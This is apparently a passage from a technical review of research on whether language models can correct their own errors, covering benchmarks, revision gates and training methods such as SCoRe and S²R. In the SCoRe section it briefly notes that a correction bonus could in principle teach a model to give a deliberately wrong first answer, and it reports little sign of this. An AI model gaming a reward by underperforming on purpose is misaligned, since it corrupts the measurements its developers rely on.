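In the baseline, Llama never named the error but still reached the right answer 70% of the time, apparently by working the problem out again without saying so. It named the error most often in the memory condition, where it also got the fewest answers right. None of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant, so the experiment is not evidence that relabelling makes answers more accurate. It does provide good evidence about whether a model reports an error, which matters when a person or another program relies on the model's intermediate results.

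Repeating a claim draws attention to it, however it is labelled. To control for this, Chen and colleagues repeated the claim within Qwen's thoughts, and the rate at which the model named the error rose only from 16.7% to 23.3%. A general warning that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of "addressability", meaning that the model has no practised way to treat a claim in its own thoughts as a separate object that it can reject.

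Their other controls suggest that much of the effect depends on what the label means, not just on the role. Putting the repeated claim in plain square brackets, with no role, raised the rate to 33.3%. A system message with a nonsense label did no better, at 30.0%, but the same message labelled as memory reached 70.0%.

All these tests also gave the model the error's location, because the repeated claim was always the false one. Chen and colleagues didn't repeat any true claims, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Anyone using the method would first need a way to find suspicious steps, which Tyen and colleagues found difficult.

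Reasoning models mostly had less room to improve. DeepSeek-R1 named the error in all 57 trials, wherever it was placed, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B did so in 76.7% of baseline trials. However, Qwen3-30B named it in 53.3% of baseline trials even with reasoning switched on, and the memory label raised its rate by 30 percentage points.

### Three explanations

These results support three explanations of why models don't correct their own errors. The model may be unable to recognise the error. It may be able to recognise it, but have seen too few corrections in training to do so unprompted. Or whether the model checks a claim may depend on how the text is labelled.

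| Explanation | What it predicts | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | The model misses the error wherever it appears | The model catches the same error in a user's message |
| Few corrections in training | Training on corrections narrows the gap between placements | An equal amount of training without corrections narrows it as much |
| Message labels | Changing only the label changes how often the model corrects the error | The gap disappears once the model has to write a new reply in both conditions |

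The models in Tsui's study corrected most of the planted errors when they appeared in a user's message, so a lack of ability can't explain why they failed to correct them in their own text. It could explain the natural errors, most of which the models missed in both places. It could also explain the results of Tyen and colleagues, whose prompts presented each solution as material to examine. Most of the models hadn't written the solutions, so a blind spot for their own text can't explain why they still struggled to find the mistakes.

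Tsui searched training data for sentences that begin with words such as "Wait" or "However". In ordinary instruction data, about 5% to 10% of responses contained one. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median response contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. This difference is weak evidence on its own, because the two kinds of data differ in many other ways, including length. However, reasoning models also had little or no blind spot, and further training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%.

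The most direct evidence about labels comes from a model's internal activity. In the revised version of the paper, Tsui identifies a direction in this activity that separates errors in the model's own output from errors in the user's message, and shifts the activity along it while the model answers. On grade-school problems with the error in the model's own output, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a shift of the same size in a random direction left it at 1.9%. Accuracy reached 65.2% when the error was moved to the user's message, so the direction explains at most part of the gap.

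The second and third explanations can both be true. Chen and colleagues suspect that labels matter because training rewards models for responding to messages from outside and seldom for acting on their own thoughts. If so, the training data created the habit and the label triggers it. The disagreement is over how many uncorrected errors come from this habit and how many the model can't recognise.

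An experiment to settle that would use errors the model made itself, mixed with an equal number of its right answers. The model would see each solution twice, once as its own and once as the user's, and write a new reply each time. Scoring would count both the wrong final answers it corrected and the right ones it made wrong, so a model couldn't score well by objecting to everything. To test the role of training data, researchers could then train two copies of the model on the same number of examples, with corrections in only one set. If the copy trained on corrections improved only on errors presented as its own, the training would have taught it to use an ability it already had. If it also caught more errors in the user's messages, the training would have improved the ability itself. The model would also solve each problem again without seeing the old solution, to show how many errors it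 could fix without detecting them.

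## Deciding when a second pass is worth running

Whatever stops models from correcting their own errors, the people who use them have to decide whether a second pass is worth its cost. Kamoi and colleagues looked for the conditions that make it worthwhile. They concluded that models revise well when they have reliable feedback, and that the difficulty lies in getting it. A model can supply its own feedback when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as when a list of politicians breaks up into separate questions about birthplaces. Otherwise it needs a reliable tool, or information that is easier to find once a draft exists. (A search engine can look for evidence about a particular claim only after someone has made the claim.)

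CRITIC, which uses search engines and code interpreters, is the standard example of outside help. Kamoi and colleagues cite the CRITIC paper as evidence that tools help and that revision without them fails to improve answers to factual questions or makes them worse. But a tool helps only if it can detect the kind of mistake the model makes. On CorrectBench, the benchmark introduced in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, CRITIC raised average accuracy by 1.8 points on CommonSenseQA and lowered it by 9.0 on GSM8K.

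### Puzzles that are easy to check

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested revision without outside help on tasks where they expected it to work. The clearest case was Boolean satisfiability, in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause might be "x1 is true, or x15 is true, or x19 is false". One puzzle with 19 variables and 40 clauses has 524,288 possible assignments, but checking one takes only 40 short steps.

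Five models each answered 234 puzzles. They then received each puzzle again, along with their own answer and an instruction to check every clause before confirming or correcting it. The table gives the scores before and after revision. All are percentages except those for Codenames, a word game with a maximum score of 3.

| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
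|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| Expert questions | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |
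| Codenames | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29 | 1.89 → 2.07 |

(The last column is Gemini 2.5 Pro for the expert questions and Gemini 3 Pro for the rest.)

On the satisfiability puzzles, Haiku corrected 42 of its 57 wrong answers and kept all 177 right ones. Mistral corrected 76 of its 153 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 81 right answers to wrong ones. Both models fixed a large share of their errors and did very little harm, as one would expect if they were really checking their answers.

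In 2023, GPT-4 failed at checking graph colourings, even though the check takes only simple steps. Newer models seem to follow such procedures more reliably, so whether a task is easy to check depends on the model as well as the task.

This result has limited practical value, because the property that makes the puzzles easy for a model to check also makes them easy to check with code. A few lines can test an assignment without error, so a user could sample answers until one passes. The first prompt also did not tell the models to check each clause before answering, so a more careful single pass might have achieved some of the gain.

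### Harder questions and a word game

The hard reasoning questions come from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a benchmark with 23 kinds of task. Revision helped all five models when they had to write an answer, but made two of them slightly worse on multiple choice. Part of the improvement probably comes from the prompts. The first prompt required the exact short answer or option letter, and only the revision prompt explicitly allowed the model to think step by step, which makes the comparison unfair by the standards of Kamoi and colleagues.

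For the expert questions, from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the first prompt did ask for step-by-step reasoning. Haiku answered 22 of 200 questions correctly at first and 27 after revision, but only 5 correctly both times. After revision, it was right on 23% of the questions it had first got right and 12% of those it had first got wrong. A model that could identify its correct answers would have kept far more of them. Revision here looks more like sampling a second answer than correcting the first, so the natural comparison would be a vote among several samples. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with voting, or with any other use of the same computation, on any task.

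In Codenames, the model sees six words, three targets and three decoys, and gives a one-word clue. A guesser earns a point for each target it picks and loses one for each decoy. Haiku replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, and its average score fell. Stav and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive revision. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85.0% of its clues and its score rose, so frequent replacement is at most a warning sign.

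Small score differences in these games may not come from revision. In Wordle, where players guess a hidden five-letter word, Mistral's average score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 even though its recorded revision rate was 0.0%.

To find out which questions benefit most from revision, Stav and colleagues had two stronger models rate 23 kinds of reasoning task from 1 to 100 on how easily someone could verify an answer and how much reasoning the task requires. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with verifiability and 0.54 with reasoning. Revision lowered scores by 4.3 points on movie recommendations, which rated low on both measures, and raised them by 10.1 points on counting objects, which rated 70 for verifiability.

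The prompts could also explain the correlation with reasoning. If only the second pass gives the model room to reason, tasks that need more reasoning will gain more from it, even if the model never notices a mistake. The correlation with verifiability is harder to explain this way. Starting accuracy does not explain it either, since it had almost no correlation with the gain (0.05). But there are only 23 tasks, and the pattern has large exceptions. Zebra puzzles, in which a solver works out from clues who owns what, gained the most, 16.2 points, despite a verifiability rating of only 36.

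### Results from 29 open models

Zhang tested revision on more ordinary tasks, and it did worse. The study covers 82 of the 87 possible combinations of 29 open models and three benchmarks. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a short passage, GSM8K has math word problems, and Corr2Cause asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

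High starting accuracy explains part of the poor result on BoolQ, where the models began between 78% and 91%. Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, which gives a break-even point of about 87%. It started above that point, at 89.3%, so it lost accuracy. Other losses are too large to explain this way. Devstral, a coding model from Mistral, fell from 91.4% to 30.5%, well below what random guessing would score on yes-or-no questions. The revision may have led the model to reverse its answers, or to write them in a form that the scoring program could not read.

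The gains on Corr2Cause also need careful interpretation. Three models started at 84.77%, and two of them kept that score after revision. These models most likely gave the same answer, presumably "no", to every question. If so, a revision that only pushed a model towards "no" would raise its score to about 85% without any causal reasoning. That could explain much of the largest gain on this benchmark, from 56.1% to 83.7% by Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B.

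Zhang also varied the wording of the revision prompt for 11 models on BoolQ, keeping their first answers fixed. One prompt was neutral, two encouraged the model to keep its answer, and two encouraged it to switch. The wording affected the results, as Huang and colleagues also found, but average accuracy fell with all five prompts. It fell least with the neutral prompt, and stronger encouragement to switch added more harmful changes than useful ones.

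### Letting the first answer decide

Revision that corrects some answers and spoils others could still be useful if a program could predict when to run it. A gate is a rule that decides whether to revise using only the first answer. Zhang's gates were small statistical classifiers trained on questions with known answers. They used signals such as the token probabilities, the margin between "yes" and "no", the length of the response, and whether a program could find a final answer in it. A rule that waits for the revised answer and then picks between the two may be more accurate, but it can't save the computation used for the revision.

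A gate has to do better than two simpler policies, keeping every first answer and revising every one. Suppose that, on $N$ questions, the gate allows $R$ repairs and $H$ harmful changes, and blocks $R'$ repairs and $H'$ harmful changes. Its gains in accuracy are then

$$\text{over always keeping: } \frac{R-H}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{over always revising: } \frac{H'-R'}{N}$$

The best example of success is Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. Its initial accuracy was 80.8%, which fell to 72.3% when it revised every answer. With the gate, revision corrected 276 of the 3,270 answers and made 106 wrong, raising accuracy 5.2 points above the initial level to 86.0%. The gate also avoided 71% of the tokens that revising every answer would have used.

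A gate trained to avoid harmful revisions can also block nearly all the benefit of revising. Revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy on Corr2Cause by 27.6 points, but with the gate its accuracy stayed at 56.1%, the same as without revision.

The gain of 5.2 points is unusual. Zhang's full gates beat both simple policies in 19 of 25 runs on BoolQ, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. The median improvement over the first answer was half a point or less on each benchmark. Zhang also chose the best of the three policies for each model and benchmark, and the chosen policy still scored below the first answers in 10 of 82 cases.

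Zhang warns that all the gate results are exploratory. The surviving records don't always show which settings a gate used, or whether it was tuned and tested on separate questions. If the questions overlapped, the reported gains are too high. Some records are also inconsistent. Three gates are listed as having revised every answer, but their accuracy differs from that of revising every answer.

These figures treat a repair and a harmful change as equally important. When they are not, Zhang proposes weighting the harm by a factor $\lambda$ and subtracting the cost of the extra computation:

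$$\Delta U = \frac{R - \lambda H}{N} - \eta\, c$$

where $c$ is the average extra cost per question and $\eta$ converts it into the same units as accuracy. The experiments used $\lambda = 1$ and ignored cost. If losing a right answer is three times as bad as missing a repair, then even Qwen2.5-7B's successful gate does more harm than good, since 276 − 3 × 106 is −42.

### Gains and costs on CorrectBench

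Results on CorrectBench are more favourable. It tests 11 correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. The average gain over a plain prompt was 12.7 points on GPQA, 5.0 on MATH and 0.2 on CommonSenseQA. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* concludes that self-correction helps most with complex reasoning.

The GPQA gain probably comes mostly from correcting bad first answers. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, but the models' first answers averaged 18.6%. Qwen2.5-7B's first answers scored 7.5%, whereas single samples from the same model scored 34.2% on the harder GPQA Diamond questions in Bahuguna's study. If a second pass only got the model to follow the answer format, the higher score would look like a large improvement in reasoning.

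The averages also appear to leave out the weakest method, Reflexion without tools. They match the published figures on MATH and most of the other benchmarks only when that method is excluded. Including it would reduce the average gain on MATH from 5.0 points to 2.9. Reflexion lost between 10 and 19 points on five of these benchmarks without tools, but gained between 2 and 8 points on the same benchmarks with external tools.

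The two rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three of the harder benchmarks are more useful for a decision. Chain-of-Verification corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and made 7.5% of its right ones wrong, so a second pass raises accuracy only if the model starts below about 84%. By this estimate, a user whose model already gets 90% of similar questions right is better off keeping its first answers.

The benchmark also compares token use on 150 MATH problems. Chain-of-Verification scored 75.0% with about 2,000 tokens per problem, and a single chain of thought scored 69.5% with about 1,800. That is a good improvement for 12% more tokens, although it amounts to only about eight problems. The other token counts are harder to trust. RARR supposedly used 533 tokens, fewer than the 791 for a plain answer with no checking step. The main comparisons don't include a majority vote, so they don't show whether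 extra samples would have been a better use of the tokens.

The models CorrectBench classes as reasoning models gained little from a second pass and took longer to run. Gemini Pro, the strongest model Stav and colleagues tested, had similarly small gains outside the puzzles and Codenames.

### Small models

Weak models have more errors to correct than strong ones, but they are also weak at judging what went wrong. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and gave them a large advantage, access to the correct answer. Whenever a model answered incorrectly, it received the correct answer and its own reasoning, wrote a hint meant to help it solve the problem without giving the answer away, and then tried the question again with the hint.

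Average accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points. As in other experiments that use the answer key to decide when to retry, accuracy could not fall, and some of the gain may be luck. The experiment did not test retrying without a hint. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that models which fail when they can see the answer are unlikely to succeed without it. That is plausible, but writing a good hint is a form of teaching, and a model might be able to fix its own solution without being able to explain how.

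Longer hints were associated with smaller gains. Many of them repeated themselves or continued the text of the problem. This could be because harder problems produce both longer hints and more failures, but Igitkhanian and Arakelyan found the same pattern in 100 examples of similar difficulty. For small models, longer critiques are probably not better.

### Restating the task instead of criticising the answer

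Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, tried a different second pass, called Self-Thought. After its first answer, the model writes a structured description of the problem instead of looking for errors. The description includes the key values, the constraints, a more general version of the task and the inputs a program would need. The model then solves the problem using this description.

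The tasks were the Game of 24, sorting words, finding a checkmate in one move, and two years of AIME problems. On the Game of 24, Self-Thought raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from 38.8% to 87.8%, while Self-Refine lowered it to 25.5%. Self-Refine changed about 63% of right answers to wrong ones, compared with about 5% for Self-Thought. Averaged over the five sets of problems, Self-Thought raised GPT-4o mini from 30% to 54%. The reasoning models improved much less, with o3-mini going from 73% to 78% and DeepSeek-R1 from 69% to 72%. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

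This may not be correction. The first prompts for the Game of 24 and word sorting did not ask the model to show its working, and the printed prompt for the new solution includes the task description but not the earlier answer. The gain may therefore come from solving the problem again with a better prompt. A variant that used the description prompt to produce the answer directly did worse on AIME, so writing the description as a separate step seems to help. The paper does not test whether the description helps just as much when the model writes it before its first answer.

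Wan and colleagues also gave smaller models a description written by GPT-4o mini, which they call task distillation. For each task, they picked one description at random from those that had led GPT-4o mini to a right answer. With it, Llama-3.3-70B went from 19.4% to 100% on the Game of 24 and from 28% to 62% on average. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 11% to 28% on average, compared with 22% when it wrote its own descriptions. This outside help takes little extra work, since every problem of the same type can reuse the description. But it isn't intrinsic correction, because the description comes from another model and selecting a successful one requires the answer key.

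Repeating the procedure could undo much of the gain. When Qwen2.5-7B sorted words using its own descriptions, accuracy rose from 13.8% to 66.3% after one round, then fell with each further round, reaching 35.0% after the fifth.

In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan and colleagues report that their methods matched or beat voting on o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. But they compared equal numbers of rounds and samples, and each round takes two calls to the model, so five rounds take 11 calls, including the first answer, while a five-sample vote takes five. Plain voting is also a poor fit for the Game of 24, because several different expressions can be correct and split the vote. The results show that restating the task can beat a small vote on some tasks, but not that it does better with the same amount of computation.

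### A decision procedure

The evidence supports some choices much better than others, so the order in which a user considers them matters.

1. Look for an outside check. If a program can test the answer, use it and let the model try again after a failure. This has the best support, provided the check is more reliable than some of the tests that GPT-4 wrote in the Reflexion experiments.

2. If there is no such check, improve the first prompt and then measure. Mark the first answers to about 200 typical questions, run the revision on all of them, and count the repairs and losses. Suppose the model gets 160 right at first, and revision repairs 12 answers and spoils 10 (invented numbers). The net gain is two answers, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about $\sqrt{22}$, or 4.7. That is no reason to pay for a second pass.

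3. Keep the first answer if the model's accuracy is near or above the break-even point, or if losing a right answer is especially costly. Zhang's results on BoolQ support this choice, as do the losses that Huang and colleagues measured for GPT-4 on GSM8K.

4. Take a vote if the answers can match exactly and the model's mistakes vary from one sample to the next. Mirzaei's equal-cost comparisons support this choice, at least for small models.

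5. Revise if the model can check the answer piece by piece, and if revision beats both the first answer and a vote using the same number of tokens on the marked questions. Satisfiability puzzles and lists of facts are the best examples so far, but neither experiment included the vote. Stop after one round unless the measurements show that another one helps.

6. Use a gate if revision makes many repairs and many harmful changes, and if there are enough marked questions to train the gate on one set and test it on another. It should beat both keeping and revising every answer on the test set. CoRefine's results suggest that a model's confidence can help decide when to stop refining, but the evidence for gates that see only the first answer is still weak.

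## Training a model to correct itself while it answers

A gate controls when a model revises its answer, but it can't improve the revision. Developers who can change the model's weights can also train it to revise well. The main training methods use known correct answers, so they depend on outside labels even if the trained model later corrects itself without help.

### A separate corrector

Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, used two models. They left the first, the generator, as it was and trained the second, the corrector, to improve the generator's drafts. To build training data, they sampled many answers to each problem, scored them, and paired each answer $y$ with a better one $y'$ to the same problem. They chose pairs with a probability proportional to

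$$\exp\bigl(\alpha\,(v(y') - v(y)) + \beta\, s(y, y')\bigr)$$

where $v$ is the score and $s$ measures how similar the two answers are. The corrector therefore practised mostly on small changes that raised the score.

In one example, Jennifer spends 20 minutes a day grooming each of her two dogs, and the task is to find how many hours this takes in 30 days. The generator wrote a program that gave the answer in minutes, and the corrector added a line that divided by 60.

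A generator with 1.3 billion parameters solved 8.6% of the problems in a version of GSM8K where each answer is a short program. Adding a corrector of the same size raised this to 21.3%. The score was 24.2% when the corrector ran only on drafts that were wrong according to the answer key. The three-point difference comes from correct drafts that the corrector made wrong, about a third of all the correct drafts.

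### Why copying corrections fails

It would be simpler for one model to both answer and correct itself, and the obvious way to teach it is to have it imitate examples of wrong answers followed by right ones. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics. After each answer, a second prompt warned the model that there might be an error and asked it to correct any error. Before this training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

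The researchers built the training examples in two ways. For the first, based on STaR, they sampled pairs of attempts from the model and kept those in which the second attempt corrected the first. For the second, called Pair-SFT, they sampled single answers and paired a wrong one with a right one for the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right, to discourage needless changes. The table gives the results as percentages, with recovery and harm rates calculated from the published figures. The last row shows SCoRe, the method they developed after seeing the others fail.

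| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| STaR, with right answers kept | 53.6 | 54.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| Pair-SFT, with right answers kept | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |

Imitation mostly changed how often the model altered its answers, and barely improved its ability to correct wrong ones. In the most extreme case, the second attempt corrected no wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", in which the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then repeat it with few or no edits.

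The other problem is that the examples contain the model's mistakes from before training, and its mistakes change as it trains. As Pair-SFT went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts and worse at correcting its new ones. Similarly, on code, Pair-SFT raised a Gemini model's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the trained model revised its own programs on HumanEval, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

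Training on artificial mistakes works no better. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted errors into chains of thought and trained models to recognise and correct them. This did not significantly improve performance even on simple tasks, although the inserted errors covered the models' real ones well. When a trained model did catch its own error, it often repeated it.

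### Two attempts and a bonus

In reinforcement learning, a program grades the model's answers and training favours the good ones. This avoids the problem of outdated mistakes because the answers, including any mistakes in them, come from the current model.

Behaviour can still collapse. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to reward the second attempt, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not grow. On the training problems, a model can score equally well by correcting a poor first attempt or by getting the first attempt right and repeating it, and the second strategy doesn't require learning to correct anything. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in models that read images. When only the final answer is rewarded, changes from wrong to right are too rare to learn from.

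SCoRe has two training stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt as it was:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, r(y_2, y^*) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr) \bigr]$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the second answer $y_2$ matches the known answer $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model's probabilities for the first attempt have moved from those of the original model. A large $\beta$ keeps the first attempt about as flawed as before, so the model can increase its reward only by improving the second attempt.

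In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus of $\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rewards. Kumar and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ above 1. With $\alpha$ set to 2 as an illustration, the totals are:

| First attempt, second attempt | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 3 |
| Right, right | 2 | 2 |
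| Right, wrong | 1 | −1 |

Without the bonus, a model gets the same reward for changing a wrong answer to a right one as for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The bonus makes the reward for a correction larger than the reward for two right answers, which could in principle teach a model to start with a wrong answer. The results show little sign of this, since first attempts were 60.0% correct with or without the bonus.

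In one problem, the trained model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplied the numbers to get 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaced the 8 with its own remainder, 1, which made the product 24, and correctly found a remainder of 3. As in many earlier examples, the model corrected its answer by reworking the problem in a slightly different way.

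On 500 mathematics problems, the model trained with SCoRe corrected 29 wrong answers on its second attempt and made 7 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 4.4 points. The paper's headline figure of 15.6 points is the difference between this gain and the untrained model's loss of 11.2 points. The trained model's final accuracy was 11.8 points higher than the untrained model's first-attempt accuracy, and 7.4 of those points came from better first attempts. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, the whole improvement came from correction, since the trained model's first attempts were slightly less accurate than the untrained model's (52.4% against 53.7%). The trained model reached 64.6% on its second attempt, a net gain of 20 problems out of 164, while the untrained model reached 56.7%.

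Removing either part of the method reduced the gain from the second attempt on the mathematics problems, to 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. A model trained by reinforcement learning to answer once is a more demanding baseline. It scored 61.8% on its first attempt, 2.6 points (13 problems) below SCoRe's score after two attempts.

SCoRe also raised accuracy more than voting alone did, whereas most prompted critiques have either failed to beat voting or not been compared with it. With 32 responses per problem, voting alone raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Sampling 16 answers, correcting each one once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. Both methods used the same number of responses, but the model also has to read each earlier answer to correct it.

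### Rewarding the check as well as the answer

SCoRe still needs a second prompt to start the correction. *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) each describe a way to train a model to write a solution, judge it, and try again if it judges the solution wrong, all within one response. Both methods first teach the pattern of solving and checking through imitation, then continue with reinforcement learning. They differ mainly in what they reward.

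| Method | Reward for solutions | Reward for verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | Both attempts, with a bonus for improvement | None |
| S²R, outcome version | The last solution only | None |
| S²R, process version | Every solution | Every verdict that agrees with the answer key |
| Spontaneous self-correction | Every solution | Every verdict that agrees with the answer key |

Rewarding verdicts directly has made only a small measured difference, although it seems likely to help because a model that can't recognise a wrong answer lacks a signal to try again. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 84.4% with the outcome version of S²R and 83.4% with the process version, while the older Qwen2-7B scored 64.8% with the outcome version and 65.4% with the process version. When Zhao and colleagues stopped rewarding verdicts, the score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 61.0% to 59.8%. These gaps are between three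 and six problems out of 500.

Ma and colleagues also compared two ways for a model to check its answer. It can solve the problem again and compare the answers, or look for a way to confirm the first answer without solving the problem again. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solving again was better at recognising correct first answers (91.2% against 82.8%) but caught fewer wrong ones (56.7% against 68.0%). A model that repeats its method may repeat its mistake and then accept the wrong answer. Ma and colleagues therefore used checks that don't solve the problem again in their training examples, despite their lower overall accuracy.

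In their largest result, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 81.6% on MATH-500 after imitating 3,111 examples of solving and checking, before any reinforcement learning. But the same number of ordinary long chains of thought from another reasoning model raised it to 80.2%, and Alibaba's own assistant version of the model scored 83.2%, so most of the gain probably came from teaching an unprepared model to answer mathematics questions properly. Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, rose only from 48.0% to 49.6% with imitation and to 55.0% with reinforcement learning.

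Zhao and colleagues report accuracy after the first and second solutions separately, which shows where their gains came from:

| Model | Before training | First solution after training | Second solution after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.2% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.8% | 77.0% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.6% | 77.8% | 77.8% |

Training a model to correct itself mainly improved its first solutions. The 8-billion-parameter model corrected 18 of its 205 wrong answers and changed 8 right ones to wrong. Zhao and colleagues consider this a success, because their rewards favour solving the problem on the first try. But only 2.0 of the 8.8 points gained by the smallest model came from correction.

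They also report an increase from 62.6% to 87.2% for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on R1's responses). The 62.6% was measured using Llama's chat format. With the format DeepSeek intended, the same model scored 88.9% with no further training.

### How checking appeared in reasoning models

According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, by starting with a base model, which had learned only to continue text, and rewarding it for correct final answers in the required format. DeepSeek did not reward the model for judging or correcting its own answers. Responses grew longer during training, and the model increasingly reconsidered what it had written, often after "wait" or "alternatively". DeepSeek called this an "aha moment".

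The training algorithm samples a group of responses to each problem and compares their rewards. In its usual form, response $i$ receives the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Suppose that two of four responses to Christina's party problem give the right answer, 24 dollars, and two give 18. The right responses score +1 and the wrong ones −1, and training makes every token in the right ones more probable. If one of the right responses includes a remark that the 0.75 already allows for absent guests, that check becomes more probable too. If checks lead to right answers more often than not, they will become more common without anyone rewarding them directly.

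The same rule also reinforces checks that had no effect, as long as the response ends correctly. The reward depends only on accuracy and format, so it doesn't penalize long responses.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so the developers gave R1 more guidance. They first trained it to imitate thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with more imitation. Some of R1's tendency to check its work may come from those examples.

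### Did base models already do this?

Several groups soon questioned whether reinforcement learning had created the behaviour. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's base model, on 500 mathematics questions. The base model already wrote "Aha" and "wait" in a fair number of responses. R1-Zero did so more often, but its responses with such reflections were not necessarily more accurate than those without.

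*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested even earlier stages of training, using unfinished versions of the open model OLMo-2. Given misleading reasoning followed by "Wait,", the model could sometimes recognise the error, long before any reinforcement learning. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B also reflects, though far less often than a version trained on R1's output.

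*SRPO* (2025) reports that rechecking and backtracking became steadily more frequent during reinforcement learning, and concludes that the model developed an ability to verify its work. The evidence is a count of responses containing phrases such as "double check" and "another way", and even "but" and "maybe". This count doesn't measure whether the model's checks find any mistakes.

The findings are compatible if reinforcement learning amplifies a habit that base models already have, as Silver and colleagues suggested. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces the word "wait" through the stages of training and, as its title suggests, concludes that the model inherited it. It treats one well-known report of the word appearing during reinforcement learning as an isolated case. But this doesn't establish where the ability to self-correct comes from, because a base model may write "wait" without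 being able to find its error. Reinforcement learning could improve that ability even if it didn't introduce the word.

### How often a check changes the answer

*First Try Matters* provides the most detailed count. It collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every point where a response reached a candidate answer, and people who reviewed 100 responses agreed with 94% of the marks. The paper counted the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection.

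More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure understates how often models correct themselves, because it is a share of all reflections. In an invented example, a model gets 80 of 100 problems right at first, checks every answer four times, and fixes three of the 20 wrong ones. Fewer than 1% of its 400 reflections are corrective, but its recovery rate is 15%. The gain in accuracy is a better measure, though it is still modest for the number of tokens used. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking would have been more useful.

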